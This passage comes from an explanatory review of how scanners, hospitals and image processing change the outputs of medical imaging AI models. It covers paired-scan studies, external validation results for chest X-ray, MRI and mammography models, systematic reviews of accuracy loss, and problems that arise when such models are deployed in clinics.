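Without the remedy, the logits for one specimen typically varied by a third or more of their mean. However, a few borderline specimens can dominate the average coefficient of variation (CoV), which also doesn't show how many predictions changed class. Suppose a specimen gets logits of 2.0 and 1.0 on two scanners. The standard deviation is 0.5, the CoV is 0.33, and the model predicts a mutation both times, with 88% and then 73% confidence. Another specimen gets 0.6 and −0.4. The standard deviation is again 0.5, but the mean is only 0.1, so the CoV is 5. This specimen's prediction did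 change, but disagreement between scanners is not always a confident error, and here the model was only 65% confident of the first answer and 60% confident of the second.

Carloni and colleagues also digitised every specimen at half the usual magnification on one of the scanners. Changing the magnification gave a CoV of 0.12 to 0.17, and changing the scanner gave a CoV 2.5 to 3.5 times as large. The scanner appears to matter more than the magnification, although some of the difference is expected because six values (for the scanners) tend to spread more widely than two (for the magnifications).

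The team also drew two-dimensional maps of the features. For four of the five foundation models, slides clustered by scanner rather than by specimen. UNI's map showed no such clustering, yet its CoV was the third highest of the five. A two-dimensional map discards most of the information in the features, so the absence of scanner clusters is poor evidence that the scanner doesn't affect a model's features.

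### The ScanGen loss

ScanGen inserts a small network $h$ between the foundation model and the classifier, and trains it to give similar features for the same specimen on different scanners. For specimens $m$ and $n$, scanners $s_1$ and $s_2$, and foundation-model features $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,d\bigl(h(x_m^{s_1}),h(x_m^{s_2})\bigr)^2+\alpha\,\max\bigl(0,\;r-d(h(x_m^{s_1}),h(x_n^{s_1}))\bigr)^2 .$$

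The distance $d$ is 0 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. The first term pulls together the features of two scans of one specimen. The second pushes apart the features of two different specimens from the same scanner until their distance reaches $r$, which the team set close to 1. Without the second term, $h$ could reduce the loss to zero by giving every slide the same features, which would be useless for prediction. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The team adds this loss to the ordinary loss for predicting the mutation. The added loss requires paired scans, which the team had for 54 specimens, but it doesn't require mutation labels for those specimens.

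Disagreement fell for all five models, by 69% for Phikon but only 8% for Gigapath. Gigapath's disagreement between magnifications rose by 11%. The AUC also rose each time, by 0.011 to 0.034. The extra network can't explain these gains, because the models without ScanGen had it too.

Some of the rise in AUC may come from familiarity with the specimen collection rather than from reduced dependence on scanners. The 54 specimens came from the same collection as the 224 test specimens, and the comparison models never trained on anything from it. The test also used the same six scanners as the ScanGen training. In a further experiment, Carloni and colleagues trained with fewer scanner types and still tested on all six. Training with three types improved agreement by 27%, and the benefit levelled off at five. Two Leica scanners were the most common pair in the worst combinations, so a team choosing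 scanners for paired training would do better to pick dissimilar machines than to add another from the same maker.

### SCORPION

*SCORPION* (Ryu, Song and colleagues, 2025), from another Lunit team, tested whether a model draws the same outlines on the same tissue when the scanner changes. Its public dataset, also called SCORPION, contains 48 stained slides, each digitised on five scanners. The team aligned the five images of each slide and cut out ten regions per slide, which gives 480 regions and 2,400 image tiles. The model labelled every pixel as cancer, the supporting tissue around it, or background. It had trained on slides from two of the five scanners, so the other three were new to it.

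The team scored agreement between two sets of outlines $A$ and $B$ with the Dice score,

$$\text{Dice}(A,B)=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|},$$

which is the F1 score applied to pixels. Five scanners make ten pairs. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average over the pairs was 84.9 and the worst pair scored 75.6. The same model scored 80.0 against human annotations on a separate test set. On the worst pair of scanners, then, it agreed with itself less well than it agreed with people elsewhere. The images differ, so that comparison is only a rough guide to scale.

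Some of the disagreement may come from the alignment. If two images are misaligned by a few pixels, even a perfect model scores below 100, and the dataset has no repeat scans on one machine from which to measure that loss. But the alignment was the same for every model, and some models agreed better than others. Randomly altering the colours or stain of the training images raised the average to between 86.8 and 88.5. Ryu and colleagues then added a loss that penalises a model for changing its outlines when only the style of an image changes, which raised the average to about 90 and the worst pair to as much as 85.4. At least part of the original disagreement must therefore have come from the model's response to the scanner.

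Agreement kept improving as the weight on this extra loss increased, but accuracy on the actual task fell once the weight passed 0.3, because the model drifted towards trivial outlines. Such outlines can score well on agreement. For example, if a model labels every pixel as background, its outputs always match.

SCORPION also shows why pairing matters. When Ryu and colleagues plotted the colour statistics of all the tiles together, the five scanners overlapped so much that they seemed hardly to differ. The researchers then subtracted from each tile the values of the same region on one reference scanner, and the scanners separated clearly, except for one that stayed close to the reference in colour. The variation between tissues had hidden the variation between scanners. A study that compares different patients on different scanners has the same problem.

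Measuring only a model's AUC can also miss the effect of a scanner. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts* (2026) found that the AUCs of models built on pathology foundation models stayed largely similar across scanners, while their calibration depended on the scanner. The same happened in the toy model.

### Travelling heads

Navarro-González and colleagues scanned the same 20 people on eight MRI scanners and compared the features produced by several encoders, the parts of networks that turn images into features. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (Luu and Tuchinov, 2026) reports that the encoders trained on anatomical labels or patients' ages produced stable features across scanners, while the self-supervised encoders, which learned from images without labels, did not. The self-supervised encoders included BrainIAC, a foundation model for brain MRI.

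The numbers match those of ON-Harmony, an existing dataset described in *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation*. It covers 20 healthy volunteers at five sites in Oxford and Nottingham. Each volunteer was scanned on six of eight scanners, and nine had five extra scans on a single machine. If Navarro-González and colleagues used these data, no volunteer in their study was scanned on all eight machines, but the repeat scans provide the baseline that SCORPION lacks.

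The use of labels in training plausibly explains part of the split between encoders, but not all of it. Training a network to predict age favors only features that help predict age. A self-supervised network often has to tell images apart or fill in missing parts of them, and the scanner's noise can help with both. Mielcarz and colleagues (2026), in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, applied seven simulated MRI faults to five foundation models, so that each altered image had an exact original to compare it with. BrainIAC was the most sensitive and 3DINO the most stable. Both are self-supervised, but 3DINO was trained on about 100,000 MRI, CT and PET scans of many parts of the body, whereas BrainIAC was trained only on brain MRI. Breadth of training may therefore matter as much as the use of labels. However, simulated faults are only a stand-in for a change of scanner,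 and a model could tolerate them and still fail on scans from another maker's machine.

Unstable features matter only if they change a model's output. Brain-age models, which estimate a person's age from a scan, offer a direct test of this because doctors and researchers treat the gap between estimated and real age as a possible sign of disease. *Repeatability and reproducibility of brain age estimates in multiple sclerosis* compares three such models on repeat scans from one General Electric (GE) scanner and two Siemens scanners, the Sola and the Vida. It measures agreement by the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of results match perfectly.

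Repeat scans on the same machine agreed closely for all three models, with correlations above 0.94. DeepBrainNet's was above 0.98, so a hospital that tested it on its own machine would have found it extremely reliable. Between machines, DeepBrainNet's correlation was 0.97 for the two Siemens scanners but only 0.63 and 0.61 between the GE scanner and each of them. Subtracting a fixed number of years from every GE result wouldn't have raised these correlations, because correlation ignores constant differences. The GE scanner changed the order in which DeepBrainNet placed the patients. This wasn't inevitable, since another of the models, brainageR, kept its correlations between machines above 0.93 on the same scans.

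### Different patients, different manufacturers

Earlier work had no paired scans. *Name that manufacturer* (Biondetti, Gauriau and colleagues, 2020) used 782 head CT scans from two Boston hospitals, half from GE scanners and half from Siemens. The two groups contained different patients but had similar distributions of age and sex. A small network could identify the manufacturer from three slices of a scan with about 98% accuracy.

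To test whether this mattered for a medical task, the team inserted an artificial sphere, standing in for a tumour, into half of the scans and trained networks to detect it. Disease appearance and label accuracy usually differ between groups of patients, but here the simulated disease looked the same in both groups and every label was correct. In the easy version all the spheres were large. In the medium and hard versions, 20% and 35% of them were smaller and fainter.

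Networks trained only on GE scans lost much of their *specificity* on Siemens scans. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that a model correctly classifies as healthy.

| Trained on GE scans | Specificity, GE | Specificity, Siemens | Sensitivity, Siemens | AUC, GE | AUC, Siemens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97.9% | 66.3% | 100% | 0.987 | 0.919 |
| Medium | 92.1% | 47.9% | 91.5% | 0.974 | 0.826 |
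| Hard | 83.3% | 45.8% | 89.4% | 0.957 | 0.784 |

On the medium and hard tasks, the networks classified more than half of the Siemens scans without a sphere as having one. The toy model made a similar error when it classified every patient on a new scanner as sick, but here the AUC fell too.

Training on Siemens scans and testing on GE scans caused less trouble. Networks trained only on Siemens scans did equally well on both makes in the easy task (about 96% accuracy), and better on GE scans than on Siemens scans in the medium one. Siemens scans were probably harder in general, since networks trained on both makes also did slightly worse on them. But this doesn't fully explain why networks trained only on GE scans did poorly on Siemens scans, because they scored 83.3% on them in the easy task, while networks trained on the same number of Siemens scans scored 95.9%.

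These figures are averages over the best six networks for each test. Biondetti and colleagues trained about 300 in all, and many failed to learn the harder tasks. The spheres also had artificial noise in place of the scanner's own, so a network could have found them by their unusual texture, a cue that wouldn't be present in the same form in a real tumour.

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, extended the comparison to MRI, CT and X-rays with real diagnoses. They divided each of seven public datasets by scanner manufacturer, trained networks on one part, and tested them on other patients from both parts. The two parts contained different patients, and the researchers didn't match the two groups. They repeated each experiment ten times with different random seeds. The table shows the average change in AUC when the test scans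 came from the other manufacturer or group of manufacturers.

| Dataset | Task | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI | Tumour in the slice | −0.16 |
| Breast MRI | Stage of the cancer | −0.03 |
| Chest X-ray | Enlarged heart | −0.07 |
| Kidney CT | Tumour in the slice | −0.06 |
| Lung CT | Malignant nodule | −0.04 |
| Head and neck CT | Tumour in the slice | −0.02 |
| Throat cancer CT | Presence of a virus | +0.01 |

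Guo and colleagues conclude that changing the scanner does the most harm in MRI (an average of −0.097), a moderate amount in X-rays (−0.067) and little in CT (−0.02). They suggest that CT is more standardised, while an MRI operator can choose several settings that change the contrast between tissues. This explanation is reasonable, but the ranking rests on very few datasets. The prostate scans alone account for the high MRI average, and performance fell less on breast MRI than on lung CT. The X-ray figure comes from a single dataset. CT isn't reliably safe either, since Biondetti and colleagues' GE networks lost up to 0.17 of AUC on it, more than the average loss for MRI.

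The prostate result also shows how testing on different patients can mislead. A network trained on Siemens scans had an AUC of 0.79 on other Siemens scans and 0.51 on scans from other makers, which is no better than guessing. This fall overstates the effect of the scanner, because even a network trained on the other makers' scans reached only 0.69 on scans of that kind, so those patients or images were harder to begin with. It is fairer to compare both networks on the same test scans. The Siemens-trained network's AUC was 0.19 lower than the other network's on the other makers' scans and 0.13 higher on Siemens scans. These differences are still large, but the scans came from three Dutch centres, so a difference in manufacturer may partly be a difference in hospital.

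Guo and colleagues rescaled the pixel values of all their images to a standard mean and spread before training. That would have protected the toy model, but the real networks still lost accuracy. Adding random noise to the training images didn't help either.

### Processing as a source

Software can produce the same kind of dependence as hardware. An MRI scanner measures *k-space*, a grid of numbers giving the strength of each spatial frequency, and a Fourier transform turns the grid into a picture. Measuring the whole grid is slow, so researchers train reconstruction models that produce a good picture from only part of it. Training requires complete grids, which are scarce. Some researchers therefore take finished pictures from a public collection, transform them back into grids, and delete part of each grid for the model to restore.

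But software has often already processed those pictures. Scanners commonly enlarge an image by surrounding the measured grid with zeros before the transform. If a scanner measures a grid of 256 by 256 numbers and pads it to 512 by 512, three-quarters of the recovered grid is zeros. A model that learns to fill the outer region with zeros restores that region perfectly, and it scores very well because the test pictures went through the same software. On raw measurements, all the missing numbers carry real information, so filling in zeros no longer helps. Shimron and colleagues warned in 2022 that reconstruction models tested on already processed public files looked better than they were.

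The padding is a background regularity that is constant across the training and test files. An experimenter can isolate its effect completely by adding different amounts of padding to the same raw scans, without rescanning any patients. In the scanner comparisons, the harm shows up as a drop in accuracy on a new device, whereas padding makes the score on the familiar data misleading.

### From paired scans to working hospitals

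Rescanning a slide changes only the last step in making the image. Another hospital would also have cut and stained the tissue differently, so paired scans of one slide probably understate the difference between two hospitals' images. SCORPION's agreement score compares a model's outlines only with each other, so it can't show which scanner's images the model outlined incorrectly.

In other ways, paired scans may overstate the danger, because clinics can restrict how they use a model. For example, *A Contrast Augmentation Approach to Improve Multi-Scanner Generalization in MRI* describes *icobrain*, a program that measures the volume of brain structures, as clinically available but reliable for tracking a patient over time only if both scans come from the same scanner or a compatible one. A hospital can avoid the error by following this rule, but it may be unable to do so if it replaces its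 scanner during a patient's treatment.

Controlled comparisons show that the device can change a model's answer, but they don't measure how often or how badly deployed systems fail. Failure rates and severity depend on which scanners hospitals own, how often they replace them, where they set the alarm threshold, and whether a doctor checks the result.

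## Results at hospitals the model was not trained on

Testing a model at another hospital approximates how well it would work if that hospital installed it. But patients, disease prevalence and labelling rules differ between hospitals along with the equipment, so any of these can cause a fall in accuracy. The most informative studies hold at least one of these factors fixed or test at enough hospitals to show a pattern.

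### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran one of the first external tests of neural networks in radiology. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They used X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana only for testing. The three sources supplied 158,323 images. The table gives each neural network's AUC.

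| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The NIH network's AUC was 0.055 lower at Mount Sinai than at NIH, and the Mount Sinai network's was 0.085 lower at NIH than at Mount Sinai. As with Guo and colleagues' prostate scans, comparing two networks on the same images is fairer. On Mount Sinai's images, the NIH network's AUC was 0.107 lower than the Mount Sinai network's. On NIH's images, the Mount Sinai network's AUC was only 0.033 lower than the NIH network's. Even a modest loss of AUC can matter in screening. At a threshold that caught 95% of sick patients, the Mount Sinai network wrongly flagged 57% of healthy patients at Mount Sinai and more than 80% at NIH.

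Both networks' AUCs fell less in Indiana, and neither drop was statistically significant. But the Indiana data included only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH network's AUC there runs from 0.644 to 0.807, which is compatible with either no drop or a drop of 0.1.

The hospitals differed in more than their equipment. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other two. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 63 years old, and NIH's were 47. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable machines, which technicians bring to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. Software labelled Mount Sinai's images and counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, whereas curators labelled Indiana's by reading the radiologists'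 reports.

The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on a pooled test set from NIH and Mount Sinai, and 0.815 in Indiana. This drop, the largest in the study, arose mostly because the pooled test overstated the network's skill. In roughly 73% of the sick–healthy pairs that determine the pooled AUC, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, so a network could order them correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that a rule using only each hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. When tested on patients from one hospital at a time, the joint network scored 0.733 and 0.805. Its result in Indiana was no worse than either, and was the best of the three networks there.

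To isolate this source-label confounding, the team built five sets of 20,000 patients. In each set, half the patients came from each hospital and 5% had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, pooled test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
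| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital predicted the diagnosis more strongly, the networks did better on the pooled test and worse in Indiana, as one would expect if they relied on the hospital instead of the lungs. The evidence for the decline in Indiana is weaker, because it depends on the same 39 X-rays and the confidence intervals of the balanced and unbalanced networks overlap.

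Confounding can occur even when a model is trained and used at one hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error in 6,254 images. The team then discovered that the wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images the hospital stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so the make of the machine provided some information about the diagnosis.

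### Brain scans rated by one radiologist

Mårtensson, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data*, removed differences in labelling from the comparison. One neuroradiologist rated all 3,117 of their brain scans for shrinkage of the medial temporal lobe, the region around the hippocampus, on a scale from 0 to 4 that doctors use in diagnosing dementia. The team trained a network called AVRA to predict her ratings and measured agreement with the weighted kappa,

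$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}|i-j|\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}|i-j|\,E_{ij}} .$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of cases that the network rates $i$ and the radiologist rates $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two sets of ratings were unrelated. A kappa of 0.70 means the average disagreement is 30% of what chance would produce. Two radiologists typically reach a kappa between 0.6 and 0.8.

Mårtensson and colleagues trained their baseline network only on scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large research project whose sites strictly harmonised their scanners. They then replaced some of the ADNI scans with scans from other sources that had the same ratings. The training set still had 1,568 scans, so only the variety of sources changed.

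| Test scans | ADNI only | ADNI and a Swedish memory clinic | ADNI, the memory clinic and other European clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| AddNeuroMed | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Clinic C1 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Clinic C2 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

AddNeuroMed is a European research collection whose scanner settings were compatible with ADNI's. The baseline network did as well on AddNeuroMed as on ADNI, although the scans came from different hospitals on another continent. C1 and C2 are ordinary clinics, each with one scanner and one protocol. Agreement fell by half at C1 but hardly at all at C2. A team that tested only at C2 would have concluded that the network was ready for other clinics.

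Several details suggest that the images caused the loss. Tissue contrast in C1's scans was visibly different from ADNI's, while the spread of the radiologist's ratings was similar at C1 and C2. Differences in disease don't explain the loss well either. ADNI contains people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy controls, yet across the European clinics the network agreed better with the radiologist on patients with Lewy body dementia (0.63) than on those with Alzheimer's (0.51). The team attributes this to the network underrating severe shrinkage, which was more common in the Alzheimer's patients.

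None of these training sets included scans from C1 or C2, so the improvement at C1 came entirely from the variety of data from other sources. When AddNeuroMed was added as well, the score at C1 reached 0.58, and the root mean squared error there fell from 0.87 of a grade to 0.60. But adding only AddNeuroMed to ADNI did not improve the score at C1 (0.33). Training on a second source that resembles the first does little to stop the network from relying on features the two share.

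Greater variety in the training data didn't help everywhere. Agreement on AddNeuroMed fell, though that set has only 122 scans and the mean squared error barely changed. AVRA received raw scans, and the team didn't test whether standardising their brightness would have prevented some of the loss. That step was enough in the toy model, so part of the loss at C1 may have been avoidable.

### Four public collections of chest X-rays

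In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven network designs on each of four chest X-ray collections and tested every network on all four. The collections were CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, ChestX-ray14 from NIH and PadChest from a Spanish hospital. They kept only images taken with the X-rays passing from back to front, and mapped the labels onto six shared categories, including pneumonia, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and "No Finding". The AUCs below are averages over the seven designs.

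| Trained on | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| PadChest | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Many of these losses are several times larger than those Zech and colleagues reported, and some of the results are close to chance. Differences in labelling rules are unlikely to explain the losses. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR both come from American hospitals and were labelled by the same software, yet models trained on one performed poorly on the other. Models transferred much better between ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, even though those datasets differ in country, language and labelling method.

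AUCs of 0.52 across six categories are suspiciously low, because a pleural effusion looks much the same in Boston and California. The publishers of these collections reduced the resolution and adjusted the contrast of their images in different ways before releasing them. If those differences explain the worst results, the results still reflect a source effect, but file processing caused it, and they may be a poor guide to how a model would perform on X-rays taken directly from a hospital.

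Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of datasets matters more than the network design, but their figures don't always fit this. Two designs trained on MIMIC-CXR had nearly identical AUCs on MIMIC-CXR (0.872 and 0.875), but one scored 0.860 on PadChest and the other 0.485. This resembles the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found when they changed only the random seed. Rafferty and Rajan used one seed throughout, so the difference could be due to the design or to chance. PadChest also had only 48 cases of collapsed lung, which leaves about five for the test set, and those few cases determine a sixth of each average.

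The thresholds failed more completely than the rankings. For each category, the pair chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on the home collection and kept it elsewhere. On a new collection, most networks caught nearly all the positive cases but also flagged most of the negative ones. One network trained on ChestX-ray14 had a sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity of 0.001 on MIMIC-CXR. (The paper's text reverses the two figures, but its table and the general pattern support this order.) Since "No Finding" is one of the categories, the network must have marked almost every X-ray as both healthy and showing every disease, which any hospital would notice within a day. Its AUC was still 0.664, so it could still rank patients to some extent, and setting new thresholds on local cases would have recovered part of its usefulness.

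The X-rays contained enough information about their source for a separate network to identify, with near-perfect accuracy, which collection each came from. Two radiologists who checked a sample of the CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR labels disagreed with many of them. Wrong labels can make a model look better or worse than it is, both on data from its training source and on data from other sources.

### Mammograms and foundation models

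Foundation models might be expected to suffer less, because their pretraining covers far more data than one hospital can supply. Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, tested 15 of them. They used *linear probes*, which are simple linear classifiers trained on the frozen features of a larger model. The probes learned three tasks, each from one source:

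- breast density in four grades, from EMBED, an American collection
- the BI-RADS score, a radiologist's rating of how suspicious an examination looks, from the Vietnamese collection VinDr-Mammo
- the presence of cancer, from an Australian collection

The team tested the models on 12 further collections and, where the labels allowed, on each other's training collections. The data came from 12 countries and included scanned film and contrast-enhanced images as well as ordinary digital mammograms.

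On average, AUC was 0.092 lower on external data for both density and BI-RADS. For cancer it was 0.017 higher. The collections define cancer differently, and some definitions make the task easier, so the increase probably doesn't mean that the foundation models were better at finding cancer in external data. For VinDr-Mammo, the researchers counted the most suspicious BI-RADS score as cancer and the two least suspicious as no cancer, which leaves out the doubtful cases in between. A Chinese collection contains almost three times as many cancers as non-cancers, unlike any screening programme. The home test set had only 44 cancers, so the AUC for cancer on that set was uncertain too.

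The next table shows the average external AUC for five of the foundation models.

| Foundation model | Pretraining | BI-RADS | Density | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Ordinary pictures | 0.635 | 0.848 | 0.677 |
| DINOv3-EMBED | The same, then EMBED mammograms | 0.601 | 0.853 | 0.626 |
| VersaMammo | Mammograms from three collections | 0.559 | 0.853 | 0.581 |
| MaMA | EMBED mammograms with text | 0.646 | 0.865 | 0.718 |
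| Mammo-FM | Mammograms from three sources with clinical reports | 0.688 | 0.846 | 0.714 |

The most relevant comparison for single-source bias is between DINOv3 and DINOv3-EMBED, which was further pretrained on mammograms from one source, EMBED. The extra pretraining lowered external AUC by 0.034 for BI-RADS and 0.051 for cancer, but slightly improved results for density, the task whose probe was also trained on EMBED. One would expect this pattern if the extra pretraining had made the features specific to EMBED. However, the same pretraining of an older model, DINOv2, barely changed its results for BI-RADS and cancer and worsened them for density, so the evidence is mixed.

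The number of sources in pretraining doesn't explain the ranking. MaMA, whose pretraining mammograms all came from EMBED, was among the best models, while VersaMammo, which drew on three collections, did poorly on two of the three tasks. Pretraining with text seems to have helped. The models pretrained on images with text had higher average external AUCs on every task, perhaps because a description of a mammogram mentions the tissue but seldom the detector. The comparison is imperfect because several models were pretrained on EMBED, which was also used as an "external" test set for BI-RADS.

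Home scores did help identify the better models. For BI-RADS, the rank correlation between home and external AUC was 0.89, so a buyer who chose the model with the best home score would have chosen well but overestimated its external performance. For cancer, the correlation was only 0.61. Nguyen and colleagues measured only AUC and left confidence for later work.

### How often accuracy falls

Systematic reviews are a better guide to the typical loss than individual studies, which can be chosen for their striking results. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) examined 86 algorithms from 83 studies. According to AuntMinnie's trade-press report on the review, *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, more than 80% of the algorithms did worse on external data, and 24% did substantially worse. A substantial loss meant a drop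 of at least 0.10 in AUC, according to Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*.

*Radiology artificial intelligence*, another systematic review from 2022, found 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison. Performance fell by 6% on average, with results ranging from a gain of 4% to a loss of 44%. The loss exceeded 10% in 17 of the 77 studies (22%). The agreement with Yu and colleagues is reassuring, although the two reviews cover much of the same period and probably share some studies. Of all the studies covered by *Radiology artificial intelligence*, 44% took their data from a single hospital and only 31% included an external test.

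Suleman and colleagues reviewed newer studies, published between 2022 and June 2025, and reported a median fall in AUC of about 0.03. This figure is a rough indication at best, because only six studies met their criteria and only four of those reported AUC both at the training hospitals and at other hospitals. Their main table also lists an MRI study of the nasopharynx, the upper part of the throat, as a study of prostate cancer.

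One of their six studies shows why a small average loss can be misleading. Harper and colleagues tested a network that finds fractures in CT scans of the neck. Its sensitivity was 85% on data from its original source and 86% on a new group of older trauma patients, but its specificity dropped from 94% to 70%. The test included only 50 patients without a fracture, so the true specificity could differ noticeably from 70%. The network may also have mistaken wear in older necks for injury, whichever scanner was used.

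Reviews can only count models with published external tests. Teams whose models failed elsewhere may not have published the results, which would make the averages too favourable. Easy test sets can have the same effect. Pearson's *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* mentions a public set of breast ultrasound images that Yu and colleagues thought contained very straightforward examples.

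The problem shows little sign of fading. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* reviews models that predict whether treatment before surgery has eliminated an oesophageal tumour. Between 2019 and 2026, AUCs rose slightly on internal data but drifted down on external data. With so few external results, the decline could mean that researchers have begun to use harder tests.

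### Models that transferred well

Some models perform almost as well at hospitals they were not trained on. Suleman and colleagues describe a commercial program, approved for sale in Europe, that detects prostate cancer on MRI. Its AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91, but its sensitivity and specificity each changed by only one percentage point. The AUC of a network that distinguishes COVID-19 from influenza on chest CT fell from 0.91 to 0.90.

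*Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of research on an eye cancer, found three models that had been tested on external data, and all three maintained their performance. One model's AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.931, possibly because growths turned cancerous at a different rate in the external group. Another had similar AUCs on internal (0.849) and external (0.861) data, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on the external data.

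The best-supported explanation for good transfer is that the new hospital acquires its images in much the same way as the training hospitals. AVRA kept its accuracy on AddNeuroMed, where the scanner settings resembled those of ADNI, but lost half its agreement at C1, where the images looked different. Training on data from several hospitals also seems to help. Suleman and colleagues found smaller losses in multicentre studies, and AVRA improved at C1 when it was trained on more varied data. But training on four types of camera wasn't enough in the retinal test by D'Amour and colleagues, and training on three collections wasn't enough for VersaMammo. The similarity of the added sources to the new hospital probably matters more than their number.

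The drop in accuracy may also depend on the type of data. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists external tests of models that detect Parkinson's disease. Two MRI models kept their accuracy, while a voice model's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78. A handwriting model's balanced accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% when its developers tested it on languages left out of training. Because that test varied the writers' native language, it is better evidence of difficulty with new populations than with new recording devices.

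The same review includes a model whose accuracy rose from 99.7% to 99.9% when it was tested on brain-wave recordings from another university. Results this close to perfect should be checked further, because an external test detects only the cues that differ between sites, and a model can pass it by using a shortcut that exists at both. For example, a model that recognises collapsed lungs by the chest tube could score well at many hospitals. Zech and colleagues raised this danger in 2018.

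Testing at several sites also shows how much a model's performance varies between them. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, nine deep networks that detect heart murmurs from sound recordings had similar AUCs, from 0.82 to 0.90, on data from their training source. Their results on outside data diverged sharply and differed between the two outside datasets. A simpler model scored 0.670 on data from its training source and 0.305 on one of the outside datasets. An AUC that far below 0.5 means that the model usually ranked patients with a murmur below patients without one. Losing a useful cue would only have reduced the model to guessing, so it must have relied on a cue whose link to murmurs was reversed in the new recordings. This can happen when the source of a recording predicts its label.

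### Approved products and working clinics

Regulators have often approved products without public evidence from several sites. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 130 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2020. For 93 of them, the public summaries reported no evaluation at more than one site. Only 41 summaries gave the number of sites, and four of those devices were tested at just one. The other 89 devices may have had broader tests that the manufacturers didn't publish, so the figure of 93 reflects what a hospital could find out before buying. By late 2023 the FDA had cleared 691 AI devices, according to an analysis that Suleman and colleagues cite.

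A deployed product can also fail by not giving a result. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, studied a Google system for screening diabetic patients' eyes at 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses often had to take the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken properly. The system rejected 393 of the first 1,838 images, or 21%, as too poor to grade. Rejection protects patients from a confident wrong answer, but it could mean a trip to a specialist on another day, even for someone whose eyes were healthy. An accuracy figure that counts only graded images would leave out these rejections and their effect on patients.

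Wrong answers are harder to document than refusals because, as Castro and colleagues pointed out, a deployed model's images arrive without verified labels. Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021), in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, recommend that hospitals continuously check the model against a sample of new images labelled by people. For a rare disease, that sample must be large. Suppose one patient in a hundred has the disease and a new scanner lowers a model's sensitivity from 90% to 80%. In a sample of 1,000 patients, about ten would have the disease, and the expected number of missed cases would rise from one to two, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

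A loss of specificity is much easier to see than a loss of sensitivity. If specificity fell from 94% to 70%, as in the neck fracture study, the same 1,000 patients would produce about 297 false alarms instead of 59. Doctors would have to look into each one, so the hospital would probably notice the problem. A missed disease may be discovered only months later, when the patient returns with symptoms, and someone would then have to go back to the original scan and connect the error with the scanner used.

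## Audits that test whether data reveal their source

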